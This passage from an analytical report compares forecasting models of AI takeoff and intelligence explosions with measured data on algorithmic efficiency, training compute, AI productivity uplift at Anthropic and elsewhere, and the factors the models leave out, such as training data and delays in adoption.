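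We can check how much these probabilities depend on r by supposing that the initial speed-up stays constant all year. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplies half of normal progress, so software must improve six times faster than usual to produce three years' worth of total progress in one year. If the initial speed-up is drawn from a range of 2 to 32, with equal weight on each doubling, about 60% of draws are fast enough. Ten years of progress would require a speed-up of 20, which about 17% of draws exceed. These results are close to the published figures. The runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down apparently almost cancel out, so both headline probabilities depend largely on a guess about the size of the initial speed-up.

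Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the limit to software progress is even more of a guess. One of them said in an online discussion of the paper that he had interviewed people about how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain, then asked reviewers to check the results. He agreed that it was fair to want a much wider range, with more weight on very large explosions. GATE's default ceiling is two orders of magnitude below the bottom of their range.

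The choice affects the size of an explosion more than its length. In the example with r at 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, software becomes 10,000 times more efficient in nine months and a million times more efficient in about 11, if we ignore the slowdown near the limit. Reaching 10¹⁶ times takes only another three and a half months.

### Experiments still need chips

The main objection to all of this is that researchers learn by running experiments, and automation doesn't supply the chips to run them on.

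A CES function shows how much this matters. Suppose research effort combines compute for experiments, K, and labour, L, with equal weights:

R = [½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Set K and L both at 1 at the moment of automation, then let L grow while K stays fixed. A 1% rise in labour now raises research effort by only 1/(1 + L^(−ρ)) per cent. For progress to keep accelerating, r has to be large enough to make up the difference:

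r > 1 + L^(−ρ)

| Labour compared with the start | ρ = 0.5 | Cobb-Douglas (ρ near 0) | ρ = −0.15 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 1.3 | 2 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 100 times | 1.1 | 2 | 3.0 | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 1.03 | 2 | 3.8 | 33 |

Even in the Cobb-Douglas case, r must now exceed 2 instead of 1, which has the same effect as Eth and Davidson halving their range. When labour and compute are good substitutes, as in the column for ρ = 0.5, the requirement falls back towards 1 because output depends increasingly on labour. When ρ is −0.5, an r of 4 isn't enough once labour has grown tenfold. The AI Futures Model's median ρ of −0.15 lies between these cases, and an explosion could run for a while before the shortage of chips stopped it. Giving compute less weight at the start would lower the first figure in every column, but the figures would still rise without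 limit where ρ is negative.

So the answer depends on a number that has to be measured. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure it in 2025, using data on the staff and compute of four leading AI companies. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace one with the other buys far more compute and spends a larger share of its budget on it. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions buys about as much compute per researcher as before.

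Whitfill and Wu estimated how well labour can substitute for compute in AI research, and got opposite results from two versions of the calculation. Labour and compute looked like good substitutes when they counted research compute as a plain quantity, but like strong complements when they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, which means a useful experiment needs more compute each year. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

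The best reply to the objection also depends on this split. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If the number of experiments grows in proportion to software efficiency, both inputs in the CES function grow together, the bottleneck disappears, and the condition is again r above 1. This works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments at a fixed level of performance, but not if they have to test ideas on the newest and largest models, which will use up whatever compute the better algorithms save. AI researchers might discover how to learn more from small experiments, but there is little evidence of this so far.

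Training time is a related obstacle. If each new generation of AI takes months to train, each cycle of the loop takes at least that long. Eth and Davidson answer that a company could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training runs. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, for example, a two-month run could take a third as long and still have ten times as much effective compute. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better software around the model, need little or no retraining. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. This is fairly convincing for one or two generations, but each cut in training time uses up gains that would otherwise have made the next AI more capable.

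We could learn more from direct experiments than from historical prices. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a company give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. It would be cheaper to vary the amount of AI labour, and cheaper still to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

In one small test, AI labour ran into sharply diminishing returns. METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 per 1% gain. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are only weak evidence about automated research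 in general.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

The models so far assume that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists at METR and several universities, write the condition in a form that also applies to partial automation. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × extra research from more capable AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

Each one is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The first is r. If automation is full, the number of chips is fixed and labour is proportional to software, the other two multiply to 1, so the condition is again that r is above 1. With partial automation, their product measures how much of the loop AI has closed so far.

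The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Historical data suggest that doubling a model's effective compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes the return to research, r, equal to 1. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. In their example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet this threshold.

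They then estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes them four times faster, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, the gain is about 9% per point. This is below 15%, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger.

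To reach the threshold, doubling software efficiency would have to double research effort, but the survey figure implies that it raises effort by about 48%. Reaching it would have required an almost twelvefold uplift over those 16 points.

The result is sensitive to the return to research, r. Another estimate in the paper has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But 9% is almost certainly too high, because the economists think the staff overestimated their uplift, and the uplift applies only to human labour. If labour accounts for a third of research costs, as one study of training costs suggests, a fourfold uplift raises total research effort by a factor of about 1.6, or 3% per point, which is well below either threshold. The conclusion that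 the loop is too weak today therefore looks fairly safe, at least for an average over the past two years, though the latest gains could be larger.

In a note published by METR (2026), two of the authors call the calculation "very loose" and name the link between capability and the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part. They find none of the arguments for a bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

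Cunningham and colleagues also explain that an acceleration could start and then fail because AI may improve only some of the algorithms that training requires. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. The whole run can never become more than twice as efficient, however efficient that process becomes. The growth spurt ends when the other process uses nearly all the compute.

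An acceleration might also be narrow. The loop requires AI to keep improving only at optimising code and at other work that a computer can check, so it could continue without AI becoming much better at the broader work that makes up most of the economy. The software models can't represent this outcome because they use one number for both kinds of ability.

Another reason to doubt that software can improve rapidly on fixed chips is technical. The models treat algorithmic progress as equally useful at every scale, but a study by Gundlach and colleagues found that the algorithms for an AI model's initial training had improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale and only 1.5 at small scale. If new algorithms help mainly in bigger training runs, then past progress depended partly on growth in compute, which these models hold fixed. One possible answer, from Cunningham and colleagues,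 is that researchers found algorithms that suit large runs because companies kept building larger computers, and would look for a different kind if the supply of chips were fixed.

### The hardware loop and the money loop

Fixing the number of chips simplifies the equations but removes two feedback loops that the Full Takeoff Model includes. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) list these loops in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* as chip technology, in which AI designs better chips, and chip production, in which AI helps make more of them. Their *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats the software loop as the classic case and considers what the other two could add.

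Davidson estimated in 2023 that hardware research has much better returns than software research, but new chips take longer to reach users than new algorithms do. Only the software loop could plausibly transform AI within months, which is why it is studied alone.

Ignoring hardware matters most when r is just below 1. Suppose the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by the number of chips, and the supply of chips grows steadily. With fixed chips, software progress would slow towards nothing. With a growing supply, it settles at a constant rate:

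growth rate of software = r/(1 − r) × growth rate of chips

At an r of 0.5, software eventually grows as fast as the chip supply. At 0.8, it grows four times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If the chip supply rises by a factor of 2.6 a year, as Kwa assumes it will until 2029, software efficiency then rises about 46-fold a year. An r of 0.8 counts as a fizzle in the software-only models, but it would mean extraordinary progress for as long as the chip supply kept growing and software stayed far from its limits. Eth and Davidson also argue, without using the formula, that an intelligence explosion is more likely than a software-only analysis implies, because companies will almost certainly keep adding chips after they automate research.

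The economy adds a further loop, because more capable AI earns money that can pay for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to include this by adding up the loops' contributions. Their survey-based estimate puts the software loop at about 0.56 of the strength it needs, so the economic loops would have to contribute another 0.44. They didn't estimate that contribution, partly because these loops are slower. But an AI company whose revenue rises can buy more chips long before the gain shows up in GDP.

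The software-only models also start where Davidson's Full Takeoff Model ends. His model calculates how fast software is improving by then, but the software-only models need an outside guess. The comparison with Davidson and Houlden's headline probabilities suggests that this guess matters about as much as r. A few equations can identify what would have to be true for progress to accelerate, but the starting speed and how easily labour and compute can replace each other have to be measured.

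## How do the models' inputs and forecasts compare with what has been measured?

Researchers have now measured several quantities that the modellers had to guess. Their estimates agree fairly well on how fast training compute grows, but differ widely on algorithmic efficiency. Most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from AI companies reporting on themselves.

### Algorithmic efficiency

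In the Full Takeoff Model, algorithmic efficiency doubles about every two and a half years, or grows 1.3 times a year. In Kwa's model, it starts out growing 5 times a year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 language models by how well they predict text, and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, efficiency grows 2.8 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

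*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after dividing out cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that this figure and Epoch AI's agree closely with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But the price study covers running models, while Epoch AI's covers training them, so the agreement could be a coincidence. Kwa assumes that training and running efficiency improve at the same rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, gives somewhat higher estimates than earlier work.

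Other estimates are much further apart. Gundlach estimates about 1.6 times a year in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an estimate of 60 times a year.

The two estimates disagree mainly because they hold different things fixed. Gundlach compares training methods at the same model size and with the same data, which excludes any gain from better data. For each benchmark score, the MIRI estimate takes the least training compute any model has used to reach it so far, and measures how fast that minimum falls. This counts anything that helps a cheaply trained model score well, including better data, practice on problems like those in the benchmark, and training on a larger model's answers. Some of these gains reflect greater ability, but others raise only the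 score, which makes the benchmark a worse measure of ability.

Takeoff models require a different number, an estimate of how much improved methods add to the largest training run. The MIRI figure is probably far too high for this purpose, because a developer reproducing last year's results with less compute has a larger model to learn from, which a frontier developer doesn't. Gundlach's is probably too low, because frontier developers do benefit from better data.

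Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that software efficiency improves severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data. That would matter for the models' structure, because their semi-endogenous law describes researchers finding new ideas, whereas better data may depend more on paying experts to write it or using existing models to generate it.

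The last column of the table shows how long effective compute would take to grow by the 6.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) that separate 37.5% from 99% automation in Kwa's model. The calculation assumes that chips grow by a factor of 2.6 a year and that both growth rates stay constant.

| Source | Growth in efficiency per year | Years to cover 6.3 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | 1.3 times | 11.9 |
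| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 10.2 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8 times | 7.3 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 7.1 |
| Kwa's model | 5 times | 5.7 |
| MIRI | 60 times | 2.9 |

This makes the disagreement look worse for Kwa's forecast than it is. The 6.3 OOMs depend on his guess at how much effective compute it takes to raise the automated share. Extrapolating from how fast the share has been rising requires neither that guess nor an estimate of software growth. According to Kwa's exchange with Lifland, the ratio of automated to unautomated work rose 2.4-fold during 2025. At that pace, the remaining 165-fold rise would take 5.8 years.

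The Full Takeoff Model and GATE can't avoid the problem this way. They use evidence about brains to set the requirement for full automation in FLOP, so any error in projected efficiency growth carries over to the forecast date of full automation.

### Training compute

Estimates of compute growth are much closer together. Alexander's figures for Bio Anchors imply that Cotra and Davidson expected physical training compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year, and that it grew about 3.6-fold. Kwa's model uses 2.6-fold annual growth until 2029, and in a later note he writes that compute is tripling every year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips (the rate at which they can move data) has grown 4.1-fold a year.

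We can check these against two values from the larger models. Davidson put the largest training run of mid-2022 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and GATE's starting value for early 2025 is 5 × 10²⁵. That is a 17-fold increase in a little over two and a half years, or about threefold a year. Replacing 2.6 with 4.1 in the calculation above brings 99% automation forward by less than a year, so the current growth of compute isn't a major source of uncertainty. How much that growth slows after 2029 is a larger source of uncertainty, and it can't be measured yet.

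Some of these figures refer to the largest training run and others to all the chips in the world. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for a minority of what companies spend on research compute, with the rest going to experiments and other development work. Kwa uses one number for both the compute used for experiments and the compute used to train the best AI, so his equations can't represent companies shifting chips from one use to the other.

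The largest training run doesn't always produce the best model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model. In a compute-centric takeoff model, all of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.5 has to count as algorithmic progress. In practice, algorithmic efficiency means whatever progress physical compute doesn't explain, so the claim that effective compute determines capability is hard to prove wrong.

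### Trials and surveys of uplift

The most careful measurements of uplift come from METR's randomised trials with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers list tasks they plan to do, METR randomly allows or forbids AI for each one, and the programmers record how long each task takes. The first trial ran from February to June 2025. METR (2026) reports on a second, which began that August with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

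| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because programmers who didn't want to work without AI didn't take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to complete without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. The withheld tasks are good evidence that the true speed-up is larger than these estimates, but we can't work out from them how much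 larger.

Surveys give much higher numbers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true figure was probably somewhat lower. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In METR's first trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those programmers had less experience with the tools than Anthropic's staff have, however.

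Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats the size of AI's productivity uplift as evidence that could settle disagreements about timelines. Its author would expect powerful AI much sooner if the uplift were far above his estimate, and guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect it later if the uplift were low.

Epoch AI used the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to study how much time AI saves the engineers who build it. It asked three AI models to estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors by day. In the second quarter of 2025, the daily total exceeded 24 hours on 2% of the contributors' working days. That share was 1% at the end of the year and 8% by the second quarter of 2026. If these estimates are roughly right, AI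 must have done much of the work on those days, since nobody could do that much in a day by hand. But the three models often disagreed by a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI also treats the hours as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or chosen simpler designs.

### What eight times more code implies

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) asks how much faster research could be going if the eightfold figure is right.

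Kwa combines code and all other work in a Cobb-Douglas function. If researchers used to spend a share c of their time on coding, and AI doesn't help with anything else, then

uplift = (increase in code)^c

With c at one half, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

This result barely changes when Kwa varies how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If code substitutes poorly, researchers finish their coding quickly and move on to other things, so coding falls to 17% of their time. To produce eight times as much code, AI must then have made coding 23 times faster, and uplift is 2.75. If code substitutes well, researchers spend 83% of their time on it, coding only has to be 4.8 times faster, and uplift is 2.91.

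Uplift is much more sensitive to c, the share of researchers' time that coding used to take. Kwa fixes c at 50% because that is roughly the median guess of the people he asked. Uplift is 1.9 if c is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%. He acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary c.

Kwa also tests some other assumptions. AI probably speeds up routine code more than code in which mistakes have serious consequences, and allowing for this lowers uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same result. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very imprecise. With that correction, uplift falls to around 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026, and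 AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

Kwa's central estimate of uplift is about 2.5. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and their doubts are reasonable because several modest corrections can together change the estimate substantially. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of what remains after adjusting for that is nearly worthless, Anthropic is producing 2.7 times as much useful code and uplift is only 1.6. On the other hand, if AI makes work other than coding 1.3 times faster, Kwa's original figure of 2.83 rises to 3.2.

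### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a large uplift may not speed up AI development very much. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that AI's effect on the company's overall pace of progress was well short of a sustained doubling. It found gains mainly in carrying out engineering work and much less in research judgement. Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't check the finding.

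An uplift of 2.83 doesn't contradict Kwa's estimate, because research also needs compute. Kwa borrows a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' speed to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times faster, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. In Kwa's own timelines model, labour has an exponent of only about 0.21, though this applies to the amount of labour rather than its speed. Even if 2.83 times the speed is worth eight times the staff, as the square-root rule in the AI Futures Model implies, progress is only 1.55 times faster.

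METR estimated in October 2026 that there was a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, mostly due to AI. That is close to Greenblatt's version, but the estimate's range is wide enough to fit the other version too.

Kwa doesn't find the absence of a doubling reassuring, because the test leaves out growth in compute. If compute grows eightfold in two years while uplift reaches 3.5, research output rises about fivefold, even though AI's help alone only just doubles it.

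### Share of code, uplift and automated share

Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 to Claude, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The share of code that AI writes can be much larger than the share of work it has automated, though people sometimes treat them as the same. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends half of them on code. AI now writes 90% of the lines, and the engineer needs eight hours to give instructions, check the results and write the rest. The same work now takes 28 hours, so uplift is 40/28, or about 1.4. In Kwa's model, uplift equals 1/(1 − f), where f is the automated share, so f is 30% here.

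The share of code can also rise without either of the others changing. If the engineer has AI write an extra tool that hardly anyone uses, AI's share of the lines goes up, but the useful work takes just as long. For this reason, Redwood Research guessed that AI could write 90% of the code while making engineers less than twice as productive.

Estimates of the share of code written by AI also depend on what counts as code. Amodei said in 2025 that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of Anthropic's teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated the average for merged code across the company at about 50%. Anthropic's later figure of 80% covers only code merged into its main codebase, while its leaders' estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experiments.

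Anthropic introduced a more direct measure of automation in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as one of several figures the public needs while governments and companies consider slowing AI development. The measure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

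Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its AI research and development. In August 2026, 26% of this work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the earlier AL4 figure as 1% in March.

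Neither percentage can be used as f. An f of 26% would give an uplift of only 1.35 and an f of 90% would give 10, whereas Kwa's estimate of 2.5 corresponds to an f of 60%. The index also rose much faster than his model allows. The ratio of AI-led work to all other work grew at least 35-fold in six months, while the ratio of automated to unautomated work in his model grows about 2.5-fold in a year. If the index kept up its six-month pace, Claude would lead 99% of the work before the end of June 2027. A better explanation for the rise is that many kinds of work were just below the line between AL3 and AL4 and crossed it together when the models improved.

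*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds existing evidence insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, partly because nearly all the evidence depends on what companies choose to release. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators check its figures from inside the company, but until they do, this criticism still applies.

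### Forecasts against events

Comparing a forecast with events tests a model's structure only if the model calculated the forecast number, and otherwise tests the guess that a forecaster entered as an input.

According to the AI Futures Project, rerunning the Full Takeoff Model with newer inputs moved its forecast for full automation from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The equations are the same, so the shift shows that the old inputs were wrong and that the forecast depends heavily on the inputs. It doesn't show whether the equations are right, because full automation hasn't happened.

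Davidson's training requirement, another input, now looks too high. If algorithms have tripled in efficiency every year since 2020 and the compute used in the largest training run has kept tripling since early 2025, the largest run of early 2026 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. On Davidson's best guesses, AI would need 40 times as much training compute to automate even 5% of the economy's cognitive tasks. His model treats AI research as easier to automate than the wider economy, but not easy enough to match Kwa's guess that AI was already doing 25% to 50% of that research. Davidson's definition of automation is stricter than Kwa's, which may explain part of the mismatch. Davidson also tried a requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP, which fits better.

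Comparing GATE's investment path with actual spending tests the model's structure, because the model's planner chooses that path. By default, the planner immediately invests 20% of world output, which *GATE* itself calls unrealistic. Actual computing investment was about 0.2% of world output in early 2025, and even if it had tripled every year from then on, it would have taken about four years to catch up. This mismatch is evidence against the assumption that investors behave like a far-sighted planner, but not against the link from compute to automation, which a user could keep while setting investment by hand.

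GATE's growth path hasn't had a fair test, because it depends on investment that nobody has made. Its date of 2034 for artificial general intelligence can't be checked yet either.

The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025, against what happened by the end of that year. In April 2026 it reported that events had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, so a month in the scenario takes about a month and a half. At that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in 2028. This is a good record for a detailed story about a fast-moving field, though the AI Futures Project was grading its own work. It is weak evidence about the model's structure, because the scenario's most distinctive claim is that AI will speed up its own development, and that effect was small enough in 2025 that a plain trend line could have done about as well.

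Some evidence from inside Anthropic bears on the models' structure, though only in a general way. As staff produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts. The evidence also supports separating research taste from coding, as the AI Futures Model does. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude must speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

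Claude's judgement improved more slowly. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In a separate set of cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' choices only about 20% of the time. Judgement and execution are evidently different skills, but nobody has yet used results like these to estimate reliably how fast research taste improves.

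### Why Kwa can't test his model on the past

METR's note on Kwa's model says that testing it on earlier years probably isn't feasible, because automation is the main thing the model adds and AI did very little AI research before 2025.

If we run the equations backwards with the middle values, and assume effective compute was already growing 13-fold a year, f was about 4% in January 2023, 9% in January 2024 and 20% in January 2025. With a labour exponent of 0.21, automation would have raised research output by about 1%, 2% and 5% at those dates. These effects are too small to detect, because published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.6 to 60 times a year.

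Older data can also mislead. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has grown 90% faster since April 2024. Automation was too small at the time to explain the change, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. Anyone who ignored this when testing for the feedback loop would mistake the effect of a new training method for the effect of automation.

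Data from 2026 onwards can test the model. Its middle values put f at about 60% in January 2027 and 78% in January 2028, which correspond to uplifts of 2.5 and 4.5. Kwa suggests tracking such figures with repeated uplift trials, staff surveys, and comparisons in which people give older AI models the tasks they now give to newer ones.

His estimate of Anthropic's uplift, 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026, allows a first check of the model. Treated as 1/(1 − f), it puts Anthropic about eight months ahead of the middle path, though still within his ranges. But the estimate measures how much faster each researcher works, while 1/(1 − f) acts as a multiplier on the number of researchers. Under the square-root rule in the AI Futures Model, working 2.5 times as fast is equivalent to having about six times the staff, which would make f 84% and put Anthropic two years ahead. Forecasters will have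 to agree on how to convert speed into staff before anyone can use uplift to test the model.

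## What do the models leave out, and which way does that push their answers?

The table shows how each model handles seven parts of AI development. "Explained" means the model calculates the part, "assumed" means the modeller supplies it as an input, and "absent" means the model doesn't represent it separately.

| Model | Software research | Hardware research | Chip supply | Investment decisions | Wider economy | Research taste | Progress after full automation |
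|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Explained | Explained | Explained | Assumed | Explained | Absent | Explained, roughly |
| GATE | Explained | Explained | Explained | Explained | Explained | Absent | Explained, roughly |
| Trend extrapolation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AI Futures Model | Explained | Absent | Assumed | Assumed | Absent | Explained | Explained |
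| Kwa's model | Explained | Absent | Assumed | Assumed | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Software-explosion models | Explained | Absent | Assumed fixed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Explained |

A model can leave out a factor without becoming less accurate. A trend line reflects everything that shaped the past data, so omitting chip supply causes no error until chip supply starts growing at a different rate.

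The "roughly" in the last column comes from the AI Futures Project, which notes that the developers of the Full Takeoff Model and GATE don't claim to model that period well. Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence follows full automation in less than a year. He reasons that by then AI would multiply the thinking devoted to software research more than tenfold, so the next doubling of software efficiency might take a month or less. He lists several things that could prevent this. For example, if AI that can do every task needs less than 10²⁸ FLOP to train, it may arrive before there are enough chips to run many copies of it.

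Most of the models also leave out training data, delays in putting AI to use, sudden jumps in capability, shortages of power and memory, and decisions to slow down.

### Training data

A larger neural network needs more examples to learn from. Under the rule Davidson used in his brain comparison, data needs grow with the square root of training compute. If physical compute covers two of the four orders of magnitude (OOMs) in his gap, crossing the gap takes ten times as much data. Davidson points out that the supply of high-quality data wasn't already doubling every one to three years, as compute was.

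*GATE* cites a projection that developers will use up the public text available for training, and warns that its own dates could be too early as a result. It predicts the problem will be worst for tasks where each example requires a robot or a physical experiment. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, which is one reason Lifland set his own forecast later than the model's.

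But AI can also produce data. At a July 2025 CSET workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a score), far more than he could have built by himself. Companies also use language models on a large scale to filter training data and grade answers. If better AI makes better training material, this creates another feedback loop, which none of these models represents separately. The evidence for its strength is thin, since the thousand environments are one person's account and may not all have been useful.

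AI can generate practice tasks most easily when a computer can check the answers, as with much of programming. Thousands of graded examples are harder to produce for work whose results take months to appear, such as choosing a research direction. Including data in the models would therefore probably delay the later milestones more than the early ones. An Automated Coder might arrive about when the AI Futures Model predicts, but a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive later than predicted, which would lengthen takeoff.

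Kokotajlo suggested one way around this in the AI Futures Project's December post. AI needs many more examples than a person does, but it might make up for that by learning from all the agents customers use. The supply of data would then depend partly on how quickly people adopt AI.

### The delay between ability and use

Businesses are adopting AI much more slowly than it is improving. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If time horizons double every four months, they quadruple over the same period. Large firms are moving faster. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect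 on operating profit stayed at 37%.

These surveys can't distinguish a delay from a disappointing product. A study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang is more informative because it measured several stages of the same work. It found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

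In Kwa's formula for uplift, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power c. If 2.8 times the coding activity yields 1.3 times the releases, c is about 0.25, half the value Kwa used for Anthropic. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code would then imply an uplift of about 1.7 instead of 2.8. A software release isn't a research result, so this shouldn't replace Kwa's estimate, but it is a reason to expect the true uplift to be lower. Lower uplift would delay both the automation of AI research and its economic effects.

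Delays in adopting AI are probably shorter inside AI companies than elsewhere. Davidson expects AI research and chip production to adopt AI quickly because they don't deal directly with the public, so they face fewer regulations and less customer distrust. CSET adds that researchers at these companies know their models' strengths and weaknesses, and often use new models before the public can. The feedback loop in AI research could therefore continue while the rest of the economy adopts AI more slowly.

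Leaving out deployment delays makes the models' economic effects arrive too early, but it can also make the economic transition look too gradual. Suppose AI becomes able to do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2036. The table shows when businesses would use it for those shares of tasks, under two assumptions about the delay.

| | 20% of tasks | All tasks | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
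| AI could do the work | 2030 | 2036 | 6 years |
| Businesses use it, always after five years | 2035 | 2041 | 6 years |
| Businesses use it, after five years at first but only one at the end | 2035 | 2037 | 2 years |

A constant delay moves the whole transition later without changing its length. But the delay may shrink as AI improves, because a more capable system can fit itself into a company's existing work and needs less supervision. In the last row, the economic effects start five years later than the models would predict, and most then arrive within two years. If capability rises steadily, AI in 2034 could do about 73% of tasks while businesses used it for less than 20%, so judging by that year's GDP would make takeoff look slower than it was.

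Slow adoption also delays AI's contribution to its own development, as Davidson notes, which lengthens the capability takeoff. This is partly because an AI company with fewer paying customers can buy fewer chips. Slow adoption can still shorten the takeoff in economic impact.

The CSET workshop considered an extreme scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret inside companies. Outsiders would see few effects until the resulting systems began operating in the world, and then very large ones. None of the models can be used to estimate how likely this is, because none represents what companies keep secret.

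### Sudden jumps

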